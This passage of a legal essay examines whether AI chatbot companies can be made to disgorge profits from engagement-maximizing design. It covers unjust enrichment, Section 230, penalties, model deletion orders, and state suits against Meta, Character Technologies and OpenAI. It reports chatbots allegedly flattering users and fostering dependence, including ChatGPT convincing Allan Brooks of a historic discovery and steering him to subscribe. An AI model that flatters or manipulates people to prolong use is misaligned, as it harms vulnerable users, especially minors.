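In the Canadian case the players also claimed unjust enrichment in the narrow sense, as Rosa does when she asks for her duplicate $400. Canadian law allows such a claim only if the defendant gained, the claimant suffered a matching loss, and the transfer had no legal justification. All nine judges found that the claim failed the last requirement, because the players said they had paid under a contract, and a company may keep what it receives under a valid contract.

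The same reasoning applies to most chatbot users. A subscriber gets a month of access for $20, and a free user gets answers in exchange for seeing advertisements. Many enjoy the conversations, and most could stop. To a skeptic, a court that calls the company's income unjust is changing the terms of a deal after both sides have performed it. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan make this objection harder to answer because they themselves describe the relationship as a bargain in which users exchange their data for the service.

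One reply is that a contract justifies only the conduct it permits, as two cases Gorsuch cites illustrate. In a Virginia case, a coal company had the right to run a railroad across a man's land to carry coal from a particular tract. It also carried coal from other tracts. The extra cars did the owner no real harm, but a jury awarded him $500. An appeals court upheld the award as a fair value for the benefit the company had taken. In a 1915 California case, tenants were allowed to plow the tops of a beet crop into the soil as fertilizer. They sold the tops as cattle feed instead and had to hand over the proceeds.

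A chatbot user might make a similar argument. If a company's terms let it use conversations to answer questions and fix errors, and it also uses them to learn which emotional appeals stop a particular person from logging off, it has arguably gone beyond its permission, as the tenants did with the beet tops. But a company writes its own terms and can give itself very broad permission, which the landlord in 1915 had no reason to give his tenants. The user would also need to show that the law protects the conversations or their privacy, because a person's attention is not clearly property in the way the beet tops were.

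The contract might also be invalid, since fraud can undo a contract and people under 18 can generally cancel theirs. The Canadian judges noted that the players had alleged nothing of this kind. A 15-year-old who paid $20 a month for a companion chatbot might well get the fees back, or $240 for a year. But the company would keep its advertising profits, and refunding a few teenagers would give it little reason to retrain its model.

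The bargain objection therefore defeats most claims by satisfied adults to get their own money back. It is much weaker against disgorgement for a separate wrong. A passenger who pays for a taxi has agreed to the fare, but not to the driver searching her bag and selling what he finds. Likewise, a company that commits fraud or invades a user's privacy can't defend itself by proving that the user also found its chatbot useful.

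### What a general standard would leave to the judge

Suppose a developer tests a warmer version of its model. Messages rise by 8%, and more users say they feel less lonely, but more say they are sleeping badly. The developer wants to know whether it may keep the extra revenue. If the only rule is that it must not profit unjustly, its lawyers can't say. It will find out years later, from a judge who knows how things turned out, and the whole profit will be at stake. Another judge might weigh the reduced loneliness against the lost sleep differently.

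The Canadian court faced a smaller version of this problem. The players argued that the machines were so deceptive that they broke a criminal ban on games similar to three-card monte, a street con in which the player bets on where a card is after the dealer moves it around. The judges unanimously refused to extend the ban to the machines. They held that a similar game must at least involve betting on the location of an object after someone has moved it, and that Parliament would have said so plainly if it had meant to outlaw deceptive games in general. Clear notice matters most in criminal law, but a company that stands to lose several years' profit also has a reasonable claim to some notice.

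Legislators can also do things a judge cannot, such as setting a date from which a rule applies or exempting AI language tutors, which are meant to hold long conversations.

The usual reply is that private law has always used open standards. Drivers and doctors manage to follow a duty of reasonable care without a list of every careless act. Defendants also have some protection from disgorgement, since generally only conscious wrongdoers owe their whole profit.

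That protection creates a difficulty for the reformers, however, because a company can hardly be conscious of violating a right that no court has recognized. Knowing of a risk that courts would recognize the right can be enough under the Restatement, but the first defendant under a new standard would have a strong argument that it did not know of that risk. Later defendants would not have as strong an argument because they could read the first judgment. A general standard might therefore take little from the companies that prompted it and deter only later ones.

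### California's compromise

California's unfair competition law already bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Because of this breadth, it may look like the most promising existing statute for a suit over engagement optimization. The main obstacle is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003).

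In the 1990s South Korea asked for bids on a military radar system. Korea Supply Company represented a Canadian bidder and expected a commission of more than $30 million if its client won. The Canadian bid was about $50 million lower than its American rival's, and Korean defense officials judged the equipment far superior. The rival, which Lockheed Martin later owned, still got the contract. Korea Supply alleged that the rival's agent had won it with bribes and sexual favors, and sued for Lockheed's profits under the unfair competition law.

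The court held that Korea Supply could not recover Lockheed's profits, even if the allegations were true. The statute lets a court "restore" money to people, but these profits had never belonged to Korea Supply. They came from the South Korean government. A private plaintiff suing alone can recover what it paid the defendant, or something in which it already has a vested interest, such as wages it has earned. Korea Supply had only hoped for a commission, which someone other than Lockheed would have paid.

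The court worried that under a wider rule, plaintiffs would use the statute to avoid bringing an ordinary tort claim, which requires much more proof. Any number of people might also claim the same profits, and the first to recover them could leave little for the direct victims. The judges described the existing law as a balance "between broad liability and limited relief", meaning that a vague standard is tolerable partly because the money at stake under it is limited. Korea Supply could still sue for damages in tort, where it would have to prove more.

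A chatbot user in California who wanted the company's advertising profits would be in much the same position as Korea Supply.

The decision pleased business groups. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed it in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp* as a check on lawyers hoping to "strike it rich". The limit has lasted. Legislators considered adding disgorgement to the statute but dropped the idea, according to FindLaw's *California Legislature Eliminates “Disgorgement Provisions” In Proposed Amendments to B&PC 17200*. The 2003 ruling did not decide whether the limit applied to class actions, but two years later a state appeals court held that it did, in *Feitelberg v. Credit Suisse First Boston* (Justia). Public prosecutors can still seek civil penalties under the law, which the 2003 ruling did not affect.

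All this concerns one statute, and a plaintiff may be able to avoid it by suing for a recognized tort. The best support for doing so is *In re Facebook Internet Tracking*, the 2020 federal appeals decision that Chao relies on. Facebook had put code on other companies' websites that sent it records of what people read there, even after they had logged out of Facebook. Users said the company had led them to expect otherwise and had used the records to build profiles for selling advertisements. Facebook argued that the users had lost nothing. The Ninth Circuit held that California law gives people a stake in profits unjustly earned from their personal data, even if the data is worth no less to them. It let privacy and wiretapping claims go ahead.

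The profits in that case, like those in *Korea Supply*, came from third parties. The users could still pursue those profits, at least past the first stage, because they alleged that Facebook had taken something from them. But the court ruled on whether the users could sue, not on what they would win, and California judges need not follow a federal court's reading of California law. A judge can also refuse disgorgement because damages are adequate, as one later did in *Rodriguez v. Google*.

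The Facebook decision supports claims to profits from engagement only where the engagement depends on misused data. A company that secretly tracked users and tuned its chatbot with the results would be vulnerable to such a claim. If users had knowingly agreed to share the data, the decision would help them very little, even if they spent just as many hours talking to the chatbot.

### Speech and Section 230

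A company that loses all these arguments may still claim that the law protects its system's output. It has two such defenses, which are hard to reconcile.

Section 230 covers only other people's content, while the First Amendment protects a speaker's own expression, so the more a company shapes the words, the weaker its Section 230 defense and the stronger its First Amendment defense. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on a suit against TikTok over a ten-year-old who died after the app recommended a "blackout challenge" video. It held that Section 230 did not cover the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression. Other courts have treated recommendations as part of publishing, which Section 230 does protect. A chatbot developer will usually have to rely on the First Amendment because its own product generates the words.

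Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* declined to decide that it does at an early stage of the case. If it does, the First Amendment would apply even if the remedy is called disgorgement. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that took criminals' earnings from books about their crimes and held the money for victims. The Court accepted the aim of stopping people from profiting by crime, but objected that the law singled out income from speech on one subject. A rule that took a developer's profits because its chatbot was too flattering would invite the same challenge.

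The First Amendment does not protect all income from speech, however. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency for review, but he published a book about Vietnam without doing so. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from the book, although the government had not alleged that it revealed any classified information. Snepp owed the money because he broke a duty he had accepted, regardless of what the book said. This is another reason for chatbot users to look for a broken promise or a misuse of data before basing a claim on the conversation itself.

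Claimants may also be able to challenge a product's design separately from its words. The parents of two boys who died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the suit, finding that Section 230 did not apply because the complaint was about a feature Snapchat had built and not about anything a user had posted. A complaint about a chatbot's late-night notifications could also fall outside Section 230. The chatbot's tone is harder to treat as design, because warmth and flattery exist only in the words of its replies. Claimants may therefore find it easier to challenge the notifications, even if the flattery does more to keep people talking.

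## The case for damages, penalties and design orders instead

Some people agree that engagement profits give companies a bad incentive but would counter it with other legal remedies. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta for civil penalties and for changes to its products. After winning some of each, he called the judgment "a blueprint" for other states, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health*. These remedies have a practical advantage over disgorgement because they don't require working out how much a company earned from a particular design.

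### Damages for injured users

The first major test of damages was a Los Angeles lawsuit against Meta and Google, brought by a young woman for harm to her mental health. She said she had become addicted to Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that the jury found both companies liable in March 2026. It awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punitive damages.

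In June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that the companies were appealing.

The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict because every defendant settled. TikTok reached a confidential deal with a Florida teenager in June, after YouTube had left the case (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled in early November. By then the trial covered claims by two teenagers, who blamed Snapchat's design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*).

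Damages avoid the problem that defeated the Canadian gamblers, because a person who proves an injury has proved the part of negligence that the gamblers could not prove. The money also goes to the people who were hurt. But $6 million is a small sum for these defendants. Meta alone took in that much from advertising about every 28 minutes in 2022.

The threat comes from the number of other claimants. If 2,000 more people each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion. Courts use early trials like these to help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. But each claimant would have to prove that the design caused the harm, when the cause might have been bullying, family trouble or an illness that would have come anyway. Confidential settlements also make it harder for other developers to learn what a similar design might cost them.

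Damages also let the company keep most of its gain. If a design keeps a million people up an extra half hour and makes one in a thousand seriously ill, the company may have to compensate a thousand people, but it keeps what it earned from the other 999,000.

### Penalties counted by the violation

A state can seek civil penalties without finding an injured person to act as plaintiff. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the maximum total depends on what counts as a violation.

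Torrez's first case accused Meta of misleading young people about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram. The judge told the jury to count one violation for each New Mexican under 18 who used a platform because Meta had not properly explained the risks, or who would have stayed away with a proper explanation. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The total was $375 million.

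The second case used the same statute, with the same $5,000 maximum per violation. It concerned what Facebook had told users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and had little to do with engagement. In September 2026 the jury found about 43.9 million violations (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*), or roughly 20 for every resident of New Mexico. At the maximum rate Meta would have owed almost $219.5 billion, more than 580 times the penalty in the first case.

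Judge Francis Mathew held that the violations justified the maximum penalty but reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Meta had proposed $3.45 billion and the state $35 billion to $40 billion. Meta argued that a massive fine would be unconstitutional and that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw, relied on or suffered from the statements. Torrez expects an appeal.

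A federal case in California shows that arithmetic alone gives little guidance on how large a penalty should be. Several states accused Meta of intentionally designing addictive products, and a judge sent most of the dispute toward an August trial (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). The states suggested a penalty of $1.4 trillion, and Meta suggested $4 million. The judge called the states' figure "unreasonable" and Meta's "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*). Meta later settled with 29 states for $17.1 billion, and the judge approved the deal (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

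Penalties can easily exceed what a company gained. In the first New Mexico case, an expert testified that Meta's own data showed 195,453 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. If Meta took in $200 a year from each, or about $39 million in total, the $375 million penalty would equal more than nine years of revenue from them, before subtracting any costs. A penalty of that size seems large enough to matter, at least within New Mexico.

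A better criticism is that the penalty has little connection to engagement. The jury counted young people whom Meta had failed to inform, so Meta would have owed the same amount whether they spent 20 minutes a day on Instagram or five hours. Another company could avoid this kind of liability by describing the risks clearly, without changing its design. Disgorgement of the profit from extra use would at least rise with that use.

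Penalties also depend on public officials. A legislature sets the maximum, and Torrez says New Mexico has not adjusted its maximum for inflation in more than 50 years. An attorney general has to decide to sue. The state keeps the money, which in New Mexico the constitution dedicates to school construction and other capital projects, according to Torrez.

### What the New Mexico judge changed, and what he left alone

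After the first jury's verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held another trial without a jury. In August he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or shared resources. He accepted Meta's comparison of its platforms to a factory and treated the harm to children as the factory's pollution.

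Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to maximize engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. The evidence included an internal presentation from 2020, with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent".

Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* compares the decree to the cleanup of a Superfund site, which is contaminated land on a US federal cleanup list. The comparison fits because Biedscheid based the amount on the cost of dealing with the harm, not on Meta's profits. The state had asked for a 15-year program, but he allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies had contributed to the problem.

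For New Mexico users under 18, Meta must stop most notifications overnight and during school hours and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It must also limit each user to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. That averages three hours a day, so it would constrain only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage users on Facebook, who spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, would have to cut back considerably.

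Biedscheid ordered no changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommendation algorithms, although he agreed that they encourage addictive use. Only Meta was in court, and he worried that restricting features its rivals also use would damage the company unreasonably. He also thought such an order would risk violating the First Amendment and Section 230. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could optimize for other goals, such as education or what users value over the long run, but Biedscheid found the state's proposals for the algorithms "vague and aspirational."

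A chatbot's training objective is the closest equivalent to the part he left alone. The decree covers Meta's chatbots only to stop romantic or sexualized conversations with minors and to stop adults from simulating such conversations about minors. It doesn't address training a chatbot to keep people talking.

The decree has other limits. It protects only young people in New Mexico, and Meta, which plans to appeal, has no deadline for the changes, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist quoted there, welcomed the rule on likes but was disappointed that the judge had left in place features that contribute to problematic use.

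### Laws on companion chatbots and addictive design

Biedscheid wrote that legislators or regulators should set the rules for features used across the industry. A statute can bind every competitor at once. Several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed or able to maintain a social relationship with a user over many conversations.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

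New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours. It also requires a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year of violations.

Neither law bans training a model to increase use. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use, but legislators removed that requirement. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another California bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of required safety measures. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might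 stop minors from using these products at all.

Washington State's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses the problem more directly. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Examples include excessive praise meant to extend use, and expressions of loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. The requirement doesn't cover adults, and it is more likely to face a First Amendment challenge because it applies to the chatbot's replies as well as the features around them.

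The European Union has used its Digital Services Act against addictive design. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations violated the act. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and change its recommendation system. These changes would affect the design much more than the New Mexico decree does. If the Commission confirms such a finding, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

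The Digital Services Act, however, mainly governs services that carry other people's content, so it fits poorly with a chatbot that writes its own. The EU's AI Act applies more directly. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the actual or likely harm, and ordinary warmth in a chatbot would probably not be enough.

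Design rules are probably the better tool where a legislature can describe the harmful feature. Anyone can check whether a break reminder appears after three hours. It is much harder to describe the difference between a kind reply and one that is kind in order to keep a lonely person online. A developer could comply with the California and New York rules and still choose whichever model gets the most messages in an A/B test.

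### Deleting the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has developed a remedy called a model deletion order. It requires a company to identify the data it obtained illegally and the models it built with that data, then destroy both.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, when the feature was on automatically for most users. Everalbum had also used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, but it paid no money.

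WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it had collected their personal information without properly notifying their parents or getting their consent. Under the 2022 settlement, WW paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, deleted the information it had collected illegally and destroyed any algorithms derived from it.

Lawyers often call an order to destroy a model "algorithmic disgorgement", but the company gives up the model and keeps whatever profit it has already earned. The model's value may be very different from that profit. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a general model and another $5 million tuning it to prolong conversations, and the tuning brings in $80 million of extra profit. If a court orders the developer to destroy only the tuned version, it loses $5 million of work and can start again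 from the general model. If the court orders it to destroy both, it loses more than $1 billion.

The legal scholar Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion is a poor remedy for many of the harms algorithms cause. It was developed to address illegally obtained data, and many harmful models were built without any. A chatbot might learn to flatter people from ratings that users gave lawfully. Destroying it would also hurt innocent people and businesses that rely on it, when retraining it might fix the problem.

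Deletion makes more sense if a developer has tuned its chatbot on private conversations it had no right to use. A deletion order would stop the developer from continuing to benefit from the data, which a payment for past profits wouldn't do.

### What the FTC can still recover

For decades the FTC had a more direct way to take money from companies, which was to ask federal courts to order refunds or disgorgement under section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. That section lets it seek a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

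The case involved Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans on misleading terms. A borrower might expect to repay $390 on a $300 loan and end up paying $975. A lower court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that section 13(b) did not authorize the award, because an injunction controls future conduct and the section does not mention money. They did not decide whether Tucker deserved to keep the money.

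The FTC can still sue for refunds or damages under section 19 of the act when a company violates certain FTC rules. If no rule covers the conduct, the FTC must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek civil penalties when a company violates an earlier FTC order or certain statutes, such as the children's privacy law in the WW case. These penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. States can sue under their own laws, as New Mexico did.

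No FTC rule bans engagement optimization in general, so the agency would have to use the slower administrative route to recover money for a first offense involving only an unfair design. That attempt could fail because a design chosen openly might not count as dishonest or fraudulent. The agency could still obtain an order to change the design, but the company would then keep what it had already earned.

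### Whether the design would still pay

Supporters of disgorgement reply that a company can pay for all these remedies and still come out ahead. Suppose a chatbot's late-night messages bring in $50 million of extra profit. A thousand users prove losses averaging $20,000, which costs the company $20 million. A state then wins the maximum $5,000 for each of 3,000 violations, or $15 million, and the company spends $5 million replacing a model it has to delete. It has paid $40 million and is $10 million better off than if it had never sent the messages. An order to stop sending them would end future profit from them but leave the company with that $10 million. A competitor might reasonably conclude that it should use the same design until someone objects.

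The reply depends on the amounts. With 6,000 violations instead of 3,000, the company would have lost $5 million overall. But neither the legislature that set the $5,000 maximum nor the jury that counted the violations would have been trying to match the profit, so whether the design was profitable would depend partly on luck. Disgorgement is meant to remove that luck by starting from the profit. It can do so only if the late-night messages violated a right of the users who sue, and in most states no statute or court decision yet establishes that they do.

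## Which legal claims against chatbot companies could support disgorgement

By October 2026, OpenAI faced about 80 injury suits and state enforcement actions in the United States, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). People who sue over an injury usually want damages, and states usually want penalties and a safer product. But some plaintiffs suing chatbot companies also want the companies' gains, and in one case a federal judge let such a claim go forward.

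### A subscription and a child's data

That case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. The app was free, but a premium version with exclusive content and faster replies cost $9.99 a month. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He quit his school basketball team, began paying for the premium version and did worse at school. He died by suicide in February 2024.

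Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. Her claims included negligence, defective design, deception and unjust enrichment. In the unjust enrichment claim, she alleged that the company had received her son's subscription fees and a large amount of his personal data. She alleged that it then used the data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data for its models.

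In Florida, a person claiming unjust enrichment must show that she directly gave the defendant a benefit, that the defendant knowingly accepted and kept it, and that keeping it would be inequitable. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed.

Character Technologies had raised the bargain objection, arguing that Sewell got the premium features in return. Florida courts reject unjust enrichment claims when the defendant gave "adequate consideration", meaning enough in exchange for what it received. Conway agreed that Sewell had received access to the app, but she was "not prepared at this stage" to call that adequate. She also left open whether his data was an "extra" outside the user agreement, an idea she took from a dispute over a subcontractor's work beyond the main contract. Similarly, a gym member who pays $40 a month has agreed to pay for the treadmills,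 but it is much less clear that she has agreed to let the gym film her and sell the footage.

The company also could not rely, for now, on any contract with Sewell. A Florida plaintiff generally can't claim unjust enrichment if an express contract covers the same subject, but Garcia disputed that a contract existed. She also canceled any that did, on the ground that her son had been a minor. The players in *Babstock*, the Canadian gambling case, had given no such reason to set their contract aside.

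Google argued that Garcia's son, Sewell, had given it nothing. Garcia replied that Google had benefited from access to models trained on users' data, but Conway rejected this theory because the benefit was indirect. Garcia also alleged that Google could see the user data itself, including Sewell's. Conway let that part of the claim continue but noted that the evidence might disprove the allegation.

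The rejected theory covers much of the money that engagement can produce. Suppose a startup trains a better model on millions of users' conversations and licenses it to a larger company. Under Conway's reading of Florida law, the users can't recover the larger company's gain from the model, because they gave their data to the startup. Conway didn't decide whether the startup's enrichment would include the better model or the license fee.

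Even the part of the claim that survived might be worth very little. If Sewell had subscribed from his first day on the app, his fees would have totaled about $110. His mother could also have asked for the value of his data, but no court has set a value for a teenager's conversations. Garcia's claim was closer to Rosa's claim for the duplicate $400 than to Rosa's claim for the $5,000 that the warehouse owner earned with her van. To recover profits the company made from other people, Garcia would probably have needed disgorgement for a separate wrong.

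Garcia's other claims are therefore at least as important. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deception to proceed. The deception claim was partly about chatbots that insisted they were real people. Garcia alleged that her son was not mature enough to understand that the character he loved was not real. A plaintiff who alleges fraud in federal court must state what the defendant obtained by it, which here might be more conversation, more data and a paid subscription. But a private plaintiff suing under Florida's consumer protection statute must show actual damages, so it is not an easy way to claim profits without proving a loss.

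### What a ruling on the pleadings decides

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks only whether the law could provide a remedy. She had seen no evidence about what data the company kept, how it used the data or what the data was worth. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial where they could have presented that evidence, so no court decided whether Character Technologies had been unjustly enriched, or by how much. Judges in other cases may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

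In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicts that the unjust enrichment ruling will not last. He points out that in ordinary contract law, courts don't ask whether each side got a good enough deal. He also argues that almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to encourage repeat business and improve its products. If that were unjust enrichment, he writes, the tens of thousands of words in privacy statutes would be unnecessary.

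This objection is strong against a claim by an adult who accepted the app's terms. A bookshop that recommends a new thriller because a customer bought the last one has not obviously taken anything from her. The objection is weaker against Garcia's claim, because a court has no agreed price to respect if a minor's contract is void. Conway also didn't invent the adequacy test, since a Florida appellate decision had made adequacy relevant to unjust enrichment. Still, Goldman is probably right that keeping a user's data can't be enough by itself. Garcia had a better argument because she alleged that the company had used a child's data to keep him on the app.

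### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also names its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It covers many subjects besides engagement, including invented legal citations and mass shootings. One part alleges that OpenAI enriches itself "at the Expense of Users", which is very close to the Restatement's wording, but none of the ten claims is for unjust enrichment.

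Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users, speak like a friend and keep suggesting new directions for the conversation. Longer conversations give the company more training data, lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions and increase its market value. The state says that value rose from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years.

A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret, because the right answer to many of users' questions is yes. The experience of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who never finished high school, is more telling. ChatGPT persuaded him that his musings about mathematics were a historic discovery, then said he would need a paid subscription to work the theory out fully, and he immediately bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI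 safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Brooks's story connects flattery to a payment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to flatter people in order to sell subscriptions. In this part of its case, Florida relies on journalism and academic studies. New Mexico had much better evidence against Meta, including an internal presentation that connected notifications to time spent. OpenAI has admitted that one version of ChatGPT gave responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", which establishes that the model flattered people but doesn't show OpenAI's motive.

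Other states may find better evidence. New York and California are leading a multistate investigation that began in June, and New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. If OpenAI chose between two versions of a model because one brought people back more often, those documents might show it.

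Florida's main claims are under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, and of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It lists features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" among the unfair practices. If a court agreed, engagement-maximizing design could itself be the legal wrong, and a user would not have to prove that the company broke a promise or stole their messages.

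But the court would first have to decide which designs are unfair. Florida courts ask whether a practice offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. They may also weigh the harm against the benefits and ask whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. In the earlier example of a developer whose warmer model makes some users less lonely and others sleep worse, a judge would have to compare those effects, and the developer could not be sure of the result in advance.

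In a more specific claim about children's data, Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI starts collecting their data as soon as they type, even if they have no account. A child without an account has not seen or agreed to the terms of service, so it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the child had exchanged the data for access to the chatbot.

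In each of these claims, Florida asks for disgorgement and restitution along with damages, penalties and injunctions. But its final list of requests includes neither disgorgement nor restitution. The list includes civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, several kinds of damages, court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, and a general request for any other appropriate relief. A judge could still award disgorgement, but it doesn't seem to be the state's priority.

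The likely amounts may explain why. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, whereas Florida says only that OpenAI earns "millions of dollars" a year in the state. The penalty may also be easier to win than disgorgement. Under the Florida statute, a company acts willfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, while under the Restatement, ordinarily only a conscious wrongdoer owes its whole profit.

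### The suits that followed

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. All the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

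According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust. They accuse the company of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. The alleged harm occurs through engagement, but the alleged legal wrong is mostly deception. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* frames that state's suit the same way. *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* (Filips, 2026) also describes alleged deceptive practices and risks to minors.

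Nebraska's suit may be a better test of claims about engagement. It relies on two general consumer protection statutes and the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The design code, passed in 2025, regulates features that lead minors to use a service more often or for longer. If the code applies to ChatGPT, the state will not have to persuade a judge that a general word like "unfair" covers those features.

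The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the suits seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and deletion of user data. OpenAI responded that it has protections for young people that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders.

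These demands resemble the ones New Mexico made in its case against Meta. The state won $942 million over harm to young people, none of it through disgorgement. An attorney general who wants a similar result has little reason to spend years proving how much OpenAI earned from a particular design.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, alleging that the company broke consumer protection laws by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

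Oregon followed on November 17 with a demand for $2.035 billion. The state accuses OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*. It also says the app's human-like design makes children emotionally dependent. Attorney General Dan Rayfield accused the company of "putting profits ahead of children's safety", but the amount he is demanding doesn't look like a measure of profit. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes it as compensation for Oregonians. Oregon has a little over 1% of the US population, so even if OpenAI earned all of its roughly $50 billion a year in the United States, the state's share by population would be about $600 million. That is less than a third of the demand, and most of it would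 have nothing to do with children.

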